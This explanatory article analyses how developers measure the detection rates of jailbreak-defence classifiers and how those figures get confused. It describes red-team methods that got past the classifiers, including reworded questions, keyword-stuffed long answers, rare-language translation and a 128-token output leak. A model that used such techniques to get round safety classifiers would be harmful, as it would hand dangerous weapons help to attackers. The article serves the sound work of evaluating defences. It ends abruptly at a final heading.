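# Measuring and comparing detection rates of jailbreak-defence classifiers

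## What a jailbreak classifier does and what "detection rate" can mean

Companies that develop large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as for instructions to make a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a prompting strategy that gets a model to give such help anyway. Refusal training stops only some of these attempts. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which the company's model Claude, with no other protection, blocked 14% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts.

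Developers therefore add a jailbreak-defence classifier as a second line of defence. This is a model, usually smaller than the one it protects, that scores a conversation for dangerous content and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. Developers publish figures for how well these classifiers work, but at least four different quantities are called a "detection rate" or read as one. A higher figure is better for two of these four and worse for the other two.

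### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

Most jailbreaks are of limited use to someone who wants to do serious harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper behind the post, starts from what a non-expert would need in order to build a weapon with a model's help. A non-expert cannot check the chemistry, so the answers have to be reliable. The work involves many separate questions, so the jailbreak has to succeed on nearly all of them. The answers also have to be specific, because general knowledge is not enough to carry out a laboratory procedure. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that meets all of these conditions across a domain, in effect removing the model's safeguards.

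The more questions an attacker needs answered, the less likely they are to get detailed answers to all of them. Suppose a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of detailed answers to all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a model of this kind, taking the 60% from their most successful red-teamer (a person invited to attack the system under agreed rules). They conclude that imperfect safeguards could still cut the help an attacker gets by orders of magnitude when a process is long. They call the model illustrative, and its independence assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, because a strategy that works on step one will probably work on step nine too.

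OpenAI set the same priority in its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate websites. The company expected that anyone using the product to cause severe biological harm would have to probe it for weeks or months, and it made universal jailbreaks the main focus of its safeguards work. Developers disagree on what share of questions a jailbreak must get answered to count as universal, so any figure about universal jailbreaks needs to be reported with the share used.

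### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier reads the user's prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer. In the system that Sharma and colleagues built, the output classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer as soon as a score is too high. It has to run while the model is writing because chat products show text as it is generated, so the user could read harmful text before a check on the finished answer blocked it.

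Some answers look harmless when read without the prompt. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the earlier pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. Their implementation used about 50% more compute than the pair.

A probe needs much less computation than a separate language model. When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token, and a probe is a small function of these numbers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, which multiplies the activations at each token by a fixed list of learned weights, adds up the products, and averages the result over all the tokens. Since the guarded model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds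 very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues put it at roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for one open model, against about 8 billion for running a small separate language model. Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues work, now uses probes in its Gemini products to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty Kramár and colleagues faced was that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones.

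Developers usually combine these parts in a cascade. In the final Anthropic system described by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the outcome. OpenAI's cascade for ChatGPT agent began with a fast filter for anything about biology and sent what it flagged to a slower reasoning model. A flag at the first stage only triggers a closer look. The Anthropic probe flags 5.5% of traffic, while the whole system refuses 0.05%, so confusing the two rates produces an error of about a factor of a hundred.

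### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Whatever its position, a classifier turns text or activations into a score *s* and flags anything whose score exceeds a threshold *τ*, which the developer picks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. This threshold is the classifier's operating point.

To see what follows from it, take an invented classifier and test it on 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless exchanges that people have labelled by hand. The outcome fits in a confusion table:

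| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 20 (false positives) | 9,980 (true negatives) | 10,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is 900 / 1,000 = 90%. The false positive rate is 20 / 10,000 = 0.2%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 900 / 920, or about 98%.

Recall is informative only alongside the false positive rate, because a classifier that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's prototype, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The later version by Sharma and colleagues added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate there. That version also had better training data and covered only chemical weapons, so the threshold does not explain all of the difference. When the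 team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of subjects, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

Developers also choose the operating point in different ways:

- Sharma and colleagues looked for the highest true positive rate that kept false positives under set limits.
- Cunningham and colleagues calibrated most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.
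- OpenAI worked from the other end with its biology filter, fixing recall at 0.95 or more and accepting the false alarms that came with it.
- Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of both kinds of error, with the heaviest weight on "overtriggering", meaning flags on ordinary traffic that has nothing to do with cyberattacks.

Two recall figures from this list would describe classifiers under quite different constraints, even if the test sets were identical.

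### Four quantities with one name

The invented classifier now goes through three more tests at the same threshold.

An evaluator sends 2,000 jailbreak prompts to a system made up of a guarded model and its classifier. The model refuses 700 by itself, and the classifier blocks 1,100 of the rest. Another 120 prompts get answers with too little harmful detail to count as successes, and the remaining 80 succeed. The attack success rate is 80 / 2,000 = 4%.

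The developer then runs the system on a month of live traffic, and the classifier blocks 2,090 of the one million exchanges. Finally, red-teamers search for strategies that work on most of a list of forbidden questions, and they find three in 300,000 queries.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result | Better when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | harmful items flagged / harmful items in the labelled set | 900 / 1,000 = 90% | higher |
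| One minus attack success rate | attacks that fail / attacks sent to the whole system | 1,920 / 2,000 = 96% | higher |
| Refusal rate on live traffic | exchanges blocked / all exchanges | 2,090 / 1,000,000 = 0.209% | lower, for a given recall |
| Vulnerability discovery rate | vulnerabilities found / thousands of red-team queries | 3 / 300 = 0.01 per thousand | lower |

**Recall** describes the classifier alone, and its meaning depends on what the labels mean. OpenAI reported a recall of 0.960 for its biology filter and 0.838 for the reasoning model behind it. The filter's figure is the share of biology-related content it flagged. Most of that content was presumably innocent, so the figure does not estimate the share of attacks caught. The reasoning model's figure comes from a deliberately hard test set that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed.

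**One minus the attack success rate** describes the whole system, and it credits the defence with every attack that fails for any reason. In the invented test the headline figure is 96%, but the classifier stopped only 1,100 of the 2,000 attacks, or 55%. In a more extreme case, Sharma and colleagues ran a random sample of prompts from their red-teaming campaign on a helpful-only model, which has no refusal training and no classifier. The attack success rate was only about 16%, so by this measure a model with no defences blocks about 84% of attacks. The success rate was probably low because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions so much that the answers no longer contained what the graders were looking for.

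The measure catches faults that recall misses. In Anthropic's first campaign, an implementation error let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and this error would not have shown up in the classifier's recall.

**The refusal rate on live traffic** (or flag rate) is mostly a measure of inconvenience. If a fraction *π* of the traffic is harmful, then

refusal rate = *π* × recall + (1 − *π*) × false positive rate.

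Suppose that one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and that the error rates from the labelled set carry over to live traffic. Per million exchanges, the invented classifier then blocks 90 harmful ones and about 2,000 harmless ones, which gives the 0.209% block rate. If its recall fell to zero, the block rate would drop only to 0.200%, and hardly anyone would notice. Precision falls from 98% on the labelled set to about 4% on live traffic, even though the classifier and threshold are the same.

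Because harmful requests are so rare, people easily write "harmless queries" when they mean "all queries". Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of all production queries refused, but Anthropic describes it in a plain-language post on the same system as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The two rates are probably close in practice, but measuring the difference would require labelled traffic.

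A higher "refusal rate" can also be better, when the requests are attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure belongs with the attack success rates.

**The vulnerability discovery rate** causes most of the confusion. Cunningham and colleagues report one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 red-teaming attempts, "corresponding to a detection rate of 0.005 per thousand queries". This rate measures how often attackers find a hole in the defence. A reader who mistook it for recall would conclude that the classifier catches almost nothing. Elsewhere they call it the "vulnerability discovery rate", which is a much better name.

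### Why none of the four gives the others

The four figures are related. Raising the threshold lowers recall, reduces the number of harmless requests refused, and should make it easier for red-teamers to find attacks that get through. But one figure can't be calculated from another, because each depends on something the others leave out.

Suppose the model behind the invented classifier refused 1,400 of the 2,000 attack prompts instead of 700. If the same share of the remaining prompts succeeded as before, the attack success rate would fall from 4% to about 1.8%, but the classifier's recall on the labelled set would still be 90%.

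The gap between recall and the discovery rate is wider and matters more. Suppose the 1,000 harmful exchanges consist of 100 from each of ten jailbreak strategies. One classifier misses ten exchanges from every strategy, while another misses all 100 from one strategy and catches everything else. Both have a recall of 90%, because recall averages over exchanges. Against the first classifier, an attacker who tries one strategy once on each of eight questions, with a 10% chance each time, gets more than five answers about once in 43,000 attempts. This assumes the tries are independent, and real attackers have better odds because they retry. Against the second classifier, the missed strategy works every time, so only that classifier has a universal jailbreak. Whether red-teamers find it in a given campaign depends on their skill, pay and patience, which a labelled set doesn't measure.

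### "From 86% to 0.005 per thousand queries"

Anthropic's post on the 2026 system reports that the first generation of classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, and that the new system has a detection rate of 0.005 per thousand queries. Anthropic does not present these figures as a single trend, but others have. *Are constitutional classifiers a reliable safety layer for enterprise Claude deployments?* (2026), an article by the security vendor NeuralTrust, lists 86%, 4.4% and "0.005 per 1,000 queries" in one row labelled "Jailbreak success rate".

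The two figures can be put in the same units, since 0.005 per thousand is 0.0005%, but they measure different things. The 86% is the share of individual computer-generated prompts that drew out a harmful answer. The 0.005 is the number of successful human-devised strategies per thousand queries, and a strategy counts as successful only if it answers more than five of eight questions in enough detail. A red-teamer who got full answers to five questions would add nothing to the numerator, but all their queries, including failed drafts, would go into the denominator. The single vulnerability that did count must have produced at least six harmful answers.

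NeuralTrust also credits the new system with stopping "99.995% of tested attacks". This figure appears to come from misreading 0.005 per thousand as 0.005 per cent and subtracting it from 100%. The correct subtraction would give 99.9995%, but neither figure is the share of attacks blocked.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons between attack success rates are "apples-to-oranges", even though those figures share a name and a general form. The two figures here have less in common, since only one of them is an attack success rate.

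A valid "before" figure for the rate of 0.005 per thousand queries would have to come from a similar campaign against an unguarded model, but Cunningham and colleagues list only guarded systems. Their highest discovery rate is 0.01871 per thousand queries, for their version of the first-generation classifiers, and their lowest is 0.00505, for the new system. The rate therefore fell by a factor of 3.7 between those two systems, whereas dividing 86% by 0.0005% would give a factor of about 170,000.

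## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

The rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries is based on one successful attack. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, and only one did. No attack got answers to all eight, so requiring all eight would have made the rate zero. Before counting successes, evaluators have to decide which questions an attacker must get answered, how detailed an answer must be, how many answers make a success, and when two successes are the same attack found twice.

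### Choosing the questions

In 2025 Sharma and colleagues ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and gave red-teamers ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions from the same field. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four companies for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They used 360 questions, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyberattacks.

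Some questions are much harder to get answered than others. Of the 85 reports graded in the 2025 programme, only four answered the hardest question in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model, while more than 30 answered the easiest. At most four reports, therefore, could have answered all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious actor would need answered.

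This also matters when the list changes between campaigns. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the third. They also gave red-teamers the old questions and their marking schemes for practice. A difference in vulnerabilities between the earlier and later systems could therefore come partly from the questions.

### Turning an answer into a pass or a fail

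Anthropic's teams grade answers against rubrics. For each question, Sharma and colleagues sampled five answers from a helpful-only model. A language model listed the topics in each answer, typically 8 to 18, with key phrases for each. It then merged the five lists into one rubric, keeping the phrases that several answers shared. An attacker's answer earns one point for each topic it covers.

Even the helpful-only answers don't get full marks on the merged rubric. Most cover about two-thirds of it. Sharma and colleagues call the average number of topics covered *α*, and they used two different pass marks:

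- in the bug bounty, *α*/2 topics, rounded up;
- in the automated tests, *α*/4 topics, rounded up, with a minimum of two.

If a rubric had 12 topics and the helpful-only answers covered eight on average, an attacker's answer would need four topics to pass in the bounty and two in the automated tests. "Half the detail of an unrestricted model" would then be only a third of the rubric, and an answer with three topics would fail in the bounty but could pass in the automated tests. The automated tests also required another language model to confirm that the answer addressed the original question, a step the bounty lacked. The 86% jailbreak success rate discussed earlier comes from the automated tests, whereas the high-risk vulnerabilities of 2026 are judged by the half-detail mark.

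"Half" has yet another meaning in the FAR.AI test. Timm and colleagues built their rubrics from the answers of a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and used the same rubrics for every company's model. Their grader gives each answer three scores between 0 and 1. To count as a successful attack, an answer must score at least 0.75 for both compliance with the request and relevance to it, and must contain at least half of the harmful items in the rubric. If all 12 topics in the invented rubric were harmful, an answer would need to contain six of them instead of four.

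The pass mark also affects how hard attackers try. In the 2025 programme, the pass mark for payment was half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so red-teamers had little reason to improve an answer that had already passed. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. In the later 2026 campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail.

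A red-teamer who chooses which answers to submit can send a prompt many times and keep the best result, so a question passes if any one try worked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each independent try has a 1% chance of success, 90 tries have about a 60% chance of at least one success.

### How many questions an attack must answer

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues cite that definition but write "a majority", which is much easier to meet. In practice, they and FAR.AI applied more exact rules.

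| Rule | Questions | Must pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharma and colleagues, main result | 10 | all 10 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, high-risk vulnerability | 8 | more than 5 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, universal jailbreak | 8 | all 8 |
| Timm and colleagues, universal jailbreak | 72 in one domain | 75% |

The 2025 programme shows how the number of successful attacks depends on the rule for success. Red-teamers sent in 113 reports. The team set aside 28 because they were not applicable, attacked the wrong domain or had been replaced by a resubmission. None of the remaining 85 answered all ten questions at half detail, which is the basis for the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak. But nine reports answered more than six questions.

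Those nine reports might well have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities a year later. The 2026 rule requires answers to more than five of eight questions, or more than 62.5%. On a list of ten, that means at least seven, which all nine reports reached. If the rule instead means "at least six out of eight", or 75%, the equivalent is eight out of ten, and anywhere from zero to nine of the reports could have qualified. Requiring more detailed answers reduces the number of successes. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as an unrestricted model's, no report contained more than five. Because real attackers can combine methods, the team also pooled each red-teamer's reports, and the best red-teamer then reached six.

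An attack that answers exactly six of eight questions is high-risk by Anthropic's rule. Whether it would be universal by FAR.AI's rule is unclear, because the paper states the threshold in two ways. Timm and colleagues present their results with a threshold of "greater than 75%", which this attack fails, but describe their procedure as using "at least 75%", which it passes. On their list of 72 questions, the first threshold requires 55 passes and the second requires 54.

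The range of subjects an attack must cover also affects whether it counts as successful. FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it works in any one of the five domains. Anthropic's eight questions cover several kinds of harm, so an attack that worked only on chemistry could be universal by FAR.AI's definition but fall short of Anthropic's threshold of six answers.

Cunningham and colleagues give enough detail to count their own results both ways:

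| System | Answered more than 5 of 8 | Answered all 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-generation design | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 1 | 0 |

The systems received different amounts of red-teaming, so these counts can't rank them. The cascade has more high-risk vulnerabilities than the exchange classifier but fewer universal jailbreaks. Its count of zero universal jailbreaks covers only the bounty programme, and expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

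### When the grader is wrong

All these counts assume that the grader can recognise a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models and graded the results in three ways. One attack translated requests into languages that are rare in training data. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the grader only checked that the answer contained no refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. For one of the models, the team read the 50 answers that one of the graders had selected, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English.

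Rubric grading is better than a search for refusal phrases, but attackers can exploit it. Sharma and colleagues found that in the most successful reports of 2025, attackers mostly either reworded the question until it was innocuous or elicited very long answers that happened to include many of the rubric's key phrases. The second approach was easier because the grader was instructed to award points for key phrases even when irrelevant text surrounded them, so that attackers could not hide harmful content from it. In one example of the first approach, the answer scored 8 out of 12, compared with 10 for a helpful-only answer, although the team judged it much less useful to someone planning harm. The nine reports above may therefore overstate what attackers obtained. That judgement comes from the developer's own reading of the reports, and a blind review by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

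Timm and colleagues checked their grader against 600 answers that members of their red team labelled by hand. The grader wrongly passed 2.3% of the answers that people judged to be failures and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, these rates were 4.6% and 24.7%.

The team calculated those rates after relabelling the 84 answers on which the grader and the first human label disagreed. Reviewers, who saw neither verdict, changed 18 of the labels, which brought the miss rate on Gemini down from 31.5%. But rechecking only the disagreements can't uncover answers that the person and the grader both got wrong, so this could only make the grader look better.

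To see what such errors do to a count, suppose an attack really succeeds on a share *p* of the questions. If the grader misses a share *m* of the successes and wrongly passes a share *f* of the failures, the expected measured share is

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

With the Gemini rates, an attack that succeeds on every question has an expected score of 75.3%, just above the 75% pass mark. If the grader's errors are independent, this attack passes the 72-question test about 59% of the time, or 48% if the score must be greater than 75%. An attack with a 90% chance of really succeeding on each question passes only about 13% of the time. False passes hardly matter here, because at a rate of 4.6% they will not get a useless attack to the 54 passes it needs.

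This calculation probably exaggerates the problem for strong attacks. Timm and colleagues found 231 universal jailbreaks on Gemini among 500 attacks assembled by an expert, which would be surprising if the grader missed a quarter of every attack's successes. Their sampling helps to explain this, because they chose about equal numbers of answers that the grader had passed and failed across Gemini and another weakly defended model. In the final Gemini labels, 64 of the 68 passed answers were real jailbreaks, and so were 21 of the 104 failed ones. If those proportions hold elsewhere, the miss rate is about 66% in a test where the grader passes 10% of answers, but only 7% where it passes 75%. The 24.7% figure therefore applies only to the mix of answers they labelled. A better correction would need human labels for attacks close to the pass mark.

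The grader's miss rate cannot be calculated for the best-defended models, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because their final labels contained no real jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors do not affect their comparison between models. The gap they found is large, with no universal jailbreaks on the newest Claude and GPT models and hundreds on two others. But their evidence that the miss rate is similar across models comes only from the two weakly defended ones.

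### When two successes are the same

The 231 attacks on Gemini represent fewer than 231 separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues built their attacks by combining 67 basic techniques, and two attacks can differ in only one technique. An attack that works in several domains counts once in the total, but near-copies count separately.

They do correct for near-copies when they estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak. First they ignore any technique that every attack uses. The similarity of two attacks is then the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two attacks with four techniques each, two of them in common, have a similarity of 2/6, or 0.33. The team uses these similarities to calculate an effective number of distinct attacks. When *n* attacks have equal weight and every pair has the same similarity *ρ*, their formula reduces to

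*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Ten attacks count as ten if they have nothing in common, about 1.8 if their similarity is 0.5, and one if they are identical. The correction is sensible, but it only compares the techniques used, and two attacks with no shared techniques may still exploit the same gap in a classifier's training.

Human red-teaming often provides no list of ingredients to compare. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as "any attack" that passes enough questions. This definition does not specify whether two red-teamers who find versions of the same trick have found one vulnerability or two, so the 13 vulnerabilities in the first-generation design could come from 13 weaknesses or considerably fewer. A developer who wanted to know how many repairs were needed would count attacks that the same repair stops as one.

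### Faults in the deployment code

One report in the 2025 programme at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to the 128-token implementation error described earlier. The classifier had detected the harmful content, but the surrounding software had not stopped it in time. The team therefore excluded the report from its count of universal jailbreaks, which stayed at zero.

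That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the classifier. Retraining it would not have fixed the fault, and the same classifier would have blocked the text if the software had been correct. But the distinction makes no difference to a user of the deployed system, because the harmful text still reached the screen. Cunningham and colleagues also found that infrastructure bugs can act as effective jailbreaks, and call reliable infrastructure "a security requirement".

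Including or excluding such faults also affects comparisons between developers' own tests and outside ones. Timm and colleagues sent their prompts through each company's public interface and graded the responses. A leak of this kind would have counted against the company, since outside testers usually cannot see which component failed. A developer can make its count comparable by publishing one number for the classifier and another for the whole system. For the 2025 programme, those would be zero universal jailbreaks of the classifier and one apparent universal jailbreak of the system as deployed.

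## Measuring the share of attacks blocked on a fixed test set

Once an evaluator has settled on a pass mark, a stored set of attacks can test any number of systems cheaply. The claim that Anthropic's first-generation classifiers blocked 95% of attacks comes from a test of this kind by Sharma and colleagues. The procedure has five steps:

1. Assemble attacks on a fixed list of harmful questions.
2. Remove those that fail even against an unguarded model.
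3. Keep some types of attack out of the classifier's training data and test on those.
4. Set the threshold so that the false positive rate stays under a chosen limit.
5. Run the attacks and report the share that succeed, or the share that fail.

The result depends on every step, and the second can change it several times over.

### Building the attack set

Sharma and colleagues started with ten questions about chemical weapons and rewrote each one in many ways by combining published jailbreak techniques, techniques from internal testing, and automatic changes to the text such as translation. Combining techniques produces thousands of attacks quickly, but many of them are similar. The held-out part of the set had 5,681 attempts. If 4.4% succeed, the usual formula for a proportion gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.9% to 4.9%. That formula assumes the attempts are independent, but these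 share ten questions and a limited set of techniques. One newly effective technique would make many more attempts succeed, so the real uncertainty is wider.

The team then discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Rewriting can garble a question so badly that no model would answer it usefully, and blocking such a prompt shouldn't count in a classifier's favour. If a share *u* of the attacks works on the helpful-only model and a share *g* works on the guarded system, the unfiltered success rate is *g* and the filtered rate is *g*/*u*. This assumes that every attack that works on the guarded system would also work on the helpful-only model. When only one attack in ten works on the helpful-only model, filtering makes the measured success rate against the same classifier ten times higher.

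Holding out attack types tests whether the classifier has learned to recognise dangerous content or only the disguises in its training data. The 5,681 attempts used techniques that the training data lacked, including some designed to get past classifiers. But Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones. They suggest that although the techniques were new to the input classifier, which reads prompts, the resulting answers may have resembled those the output classifier had trained on. They add that the held-out attacks tended to make the guarded model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious. Held-out attacks can therefore still be fairly easy for one part of a system to detect.

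### Two tests of the 2025 classifiers

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random 10% of the queries from their bug bounty. The two tests gave very different success rates:

| | Synthetic attacks | Replayed red-team queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered against a helpful-only model | yes | no |
| Pass mark | a quarter of the helpful-only detail | half of the helpful-only detail |
| Classifiers | improved version, chemical weapons only | prototype, wider range of weapons |
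| Success without classifiers | 86% | about 14% |
| Success with classifiers | under 5% (later given as 4.4%) | 0.5% |
| Relative reduction | about 95% | about 96% |

The final success rates differ about ninefold, yet the relative reductions are almost the same. Only about 16% of the replayed queries succeeded on the helpful-only model. The rest count in the denominator both before and after the classifiers are added, so they lower both success rates by the same factor and cancel out of the relative reduction.

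Dividing the replay's success rates by 16%, to estimate roughly what filtering would have done, gives about 88% without classifiers and about 3% with them. These are close to the synthetic test's 86% and 4.4%, but the agreement is partly luck. The tests also used different classifiers and pass marks, and these figures don't show how much each difference matters. In the replay, the input classifier alone cut the success rate from about 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

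### Fixing the operating point

The prototype that had a 0.5% attack success rate in the replay test also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for any product.

A simple model shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose a classifier's scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 for harmless exchanges and mean 3 for attacks, both with a standard deviation of 1. Write Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. At threshold *τ*, the false positive rate is 1 − Φ(*τ*) and the recall is Φ(3 − *τ*). At the refusal rates of the prototype, the improved 2025 version and the 2026 system, this one invented classifier would perform as follows:

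| Harmless exchanges refused | Threshold | Attacks flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 44% | 0.15 | 99.8% |
| 0.38% | 2.67 | 63% |
| 0.05% | 3.29 | 39% |

The two means would have to be about 4.9 standard deviations apart, instead of 3, for the classifier to flag 95% of attacks while refusing only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, but a developer who cuts refusals this far while keeping recall high must have a classifier that separates attacks from harmless exchanges much better.

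Evaluators therefore fix the false positive rate before they compare recall. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifiers could raise the false positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points in longer conversations, and the rate could not exceed 5% in single-question ones. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that models tend to refuse, the classifiers could raise the rate by at most 5 percentage points.

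Adding examples of harmless topics to the training data improved robustness against attacks by more than 40%. Sharma and colleagues think the examples helped the classifier recognise the harmless queries used to calibrate its threshold. With fewer false alarms, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

The team chose the thresholds that did best on its "jailbreaking dataset". If this dataset included the held-out attacks, the published success rate makes the defence look better than it is. The effect is probably small, because tuning two thresholds leaves little room for overfitting to thousands of attacks.

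A false positive rate also depends on the kind of traffic used to measure it. The improved classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. A chemist would have questions flagged far more often than the 0.38% rate implies. Cunningham and colleagues met the same problem in 2026. They calibrated a probe and two larger classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did.

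A refusal rate measured on a public collection also does not carry over to a product. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation design and calibrated it to the same 0.1% of WildChat as their exchange classifier. On production traffic, the rebuilt design refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier 0.038%. The improvement from 0.38% to 0.05% compares two different measures. The 0.38% was an increase over the model's own refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of all production queries. Compared with the rebuilt first-generation design, refusals fell by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%.

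Developers also change the threshold between products. For its 2026 model Fable 5, Anthropic widened the "safety margin", its term for the probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks to be more certain of catching dangerous ones. A recall figure from an earlier model would not apply to Fable 5's classifiers even if nothing else had changed.

### Replaying 7,000 red-team exchanges in 2026

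Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had never entered the training data. Splitting the data by person instead of by technique keeps one person's habits from appearing in both the training and test sets, although two red-teamers can still have the same idea. At the 0.1% operating point, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe, and combining the probe with a small external classifier did better.

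That 1.4% is about 98 exchanges out of 7,000. If half of the 7,000 would have failed even without the probe, it let through 2.8% of the 3,500 that would have succeeded.

Two choices in the test probably favour the classifiers. First, the team picked the weights for each combination of classifiers to minimise attack success on the test set itself. This bias should be small, because equal weights did nearly as well for the best combination. Second, the team counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, even though the user might have read something harmful before the classifier stopped the answer. The team acknowledges that this may understate attack success.

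Sharma and colleagues measured this leak for the 2025 system. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 outputs from their synthetic attacks. They then cut each answer off at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it, and a language model labelled 117 of these fragments harmful. Counting those as successes raises the share of attacks that got through from 3.3% to about 4.5%, an increase of more than a third.

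### Repeated attempts

A success rate per attempt understates what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The table applies this to the three success rates above:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
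| 4.4% | 36% | 89% | 99% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 76% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |

If 4.4% of attacks get through, an attacker needs 16 attempts to have a better than 50% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If 0.5% get through, the attacker needs 139. A single harmful answer gives the attacker much less than a universal jailbreak would.

The formula is valid only if every attempt has the same chance of success and the outcomes are independent, and a fixed test set establishes neither. A 4.4% success rate could mean that every prompt works 4.4% of the time, or that 4.4% of the prompts always work and the others never do, in which case resending a blocked prompt is useless. The truth is probably in between. The guarded model's output is partly random, so its answer to a prompt can change between attempts, but an input classifier will normally give an identical prompt the same score.

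When prompts differ in strength, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the benefit of resending them. Suppose half the prompts never work and the other half work 8.8% of the time. The average is still 4.4%, but at least one of ten attempts with a randomly chosen prompt succeeds about 30% of the time, not the 36% the formula gives. An evaluator can avoid assuming that all prompts are equally strong by sending each one *k* times and reporting the share that succeed at least once. The formula can also understate the benefit of repeated attempts, because it leaves out how an attacker improves by learning from each refusal.

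### Recall figures from developers

Developers that use a cascade sometimes publish recall for each stage, and readers naturally want a single figure for the whole. A cascade blocks a harmful exchange only if both stages flag it, so

overall recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on what the first stage passes up.

The product of OpenAI's two figures for ChatGPT agent (0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80) is not a sound estimate of the share of dangerous requests blocked, because the first figure covers biology content in general and the second comes from a deliberately hard test set.

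OpenAI's 2026 figures for Astra are refusal rates under jailbreak attempts. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Greater caution alone could produce some of that gain, so the figure should be reported with how often each model refuses harmless requests about computer security.

An accurate recall figure applies only to the traffic the classifier screens. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites a report by Anthropic, the company's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms. Whatever the classifiers' recall on a test set, it was zero for those exchanges.

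### The MLCommons resilience gap

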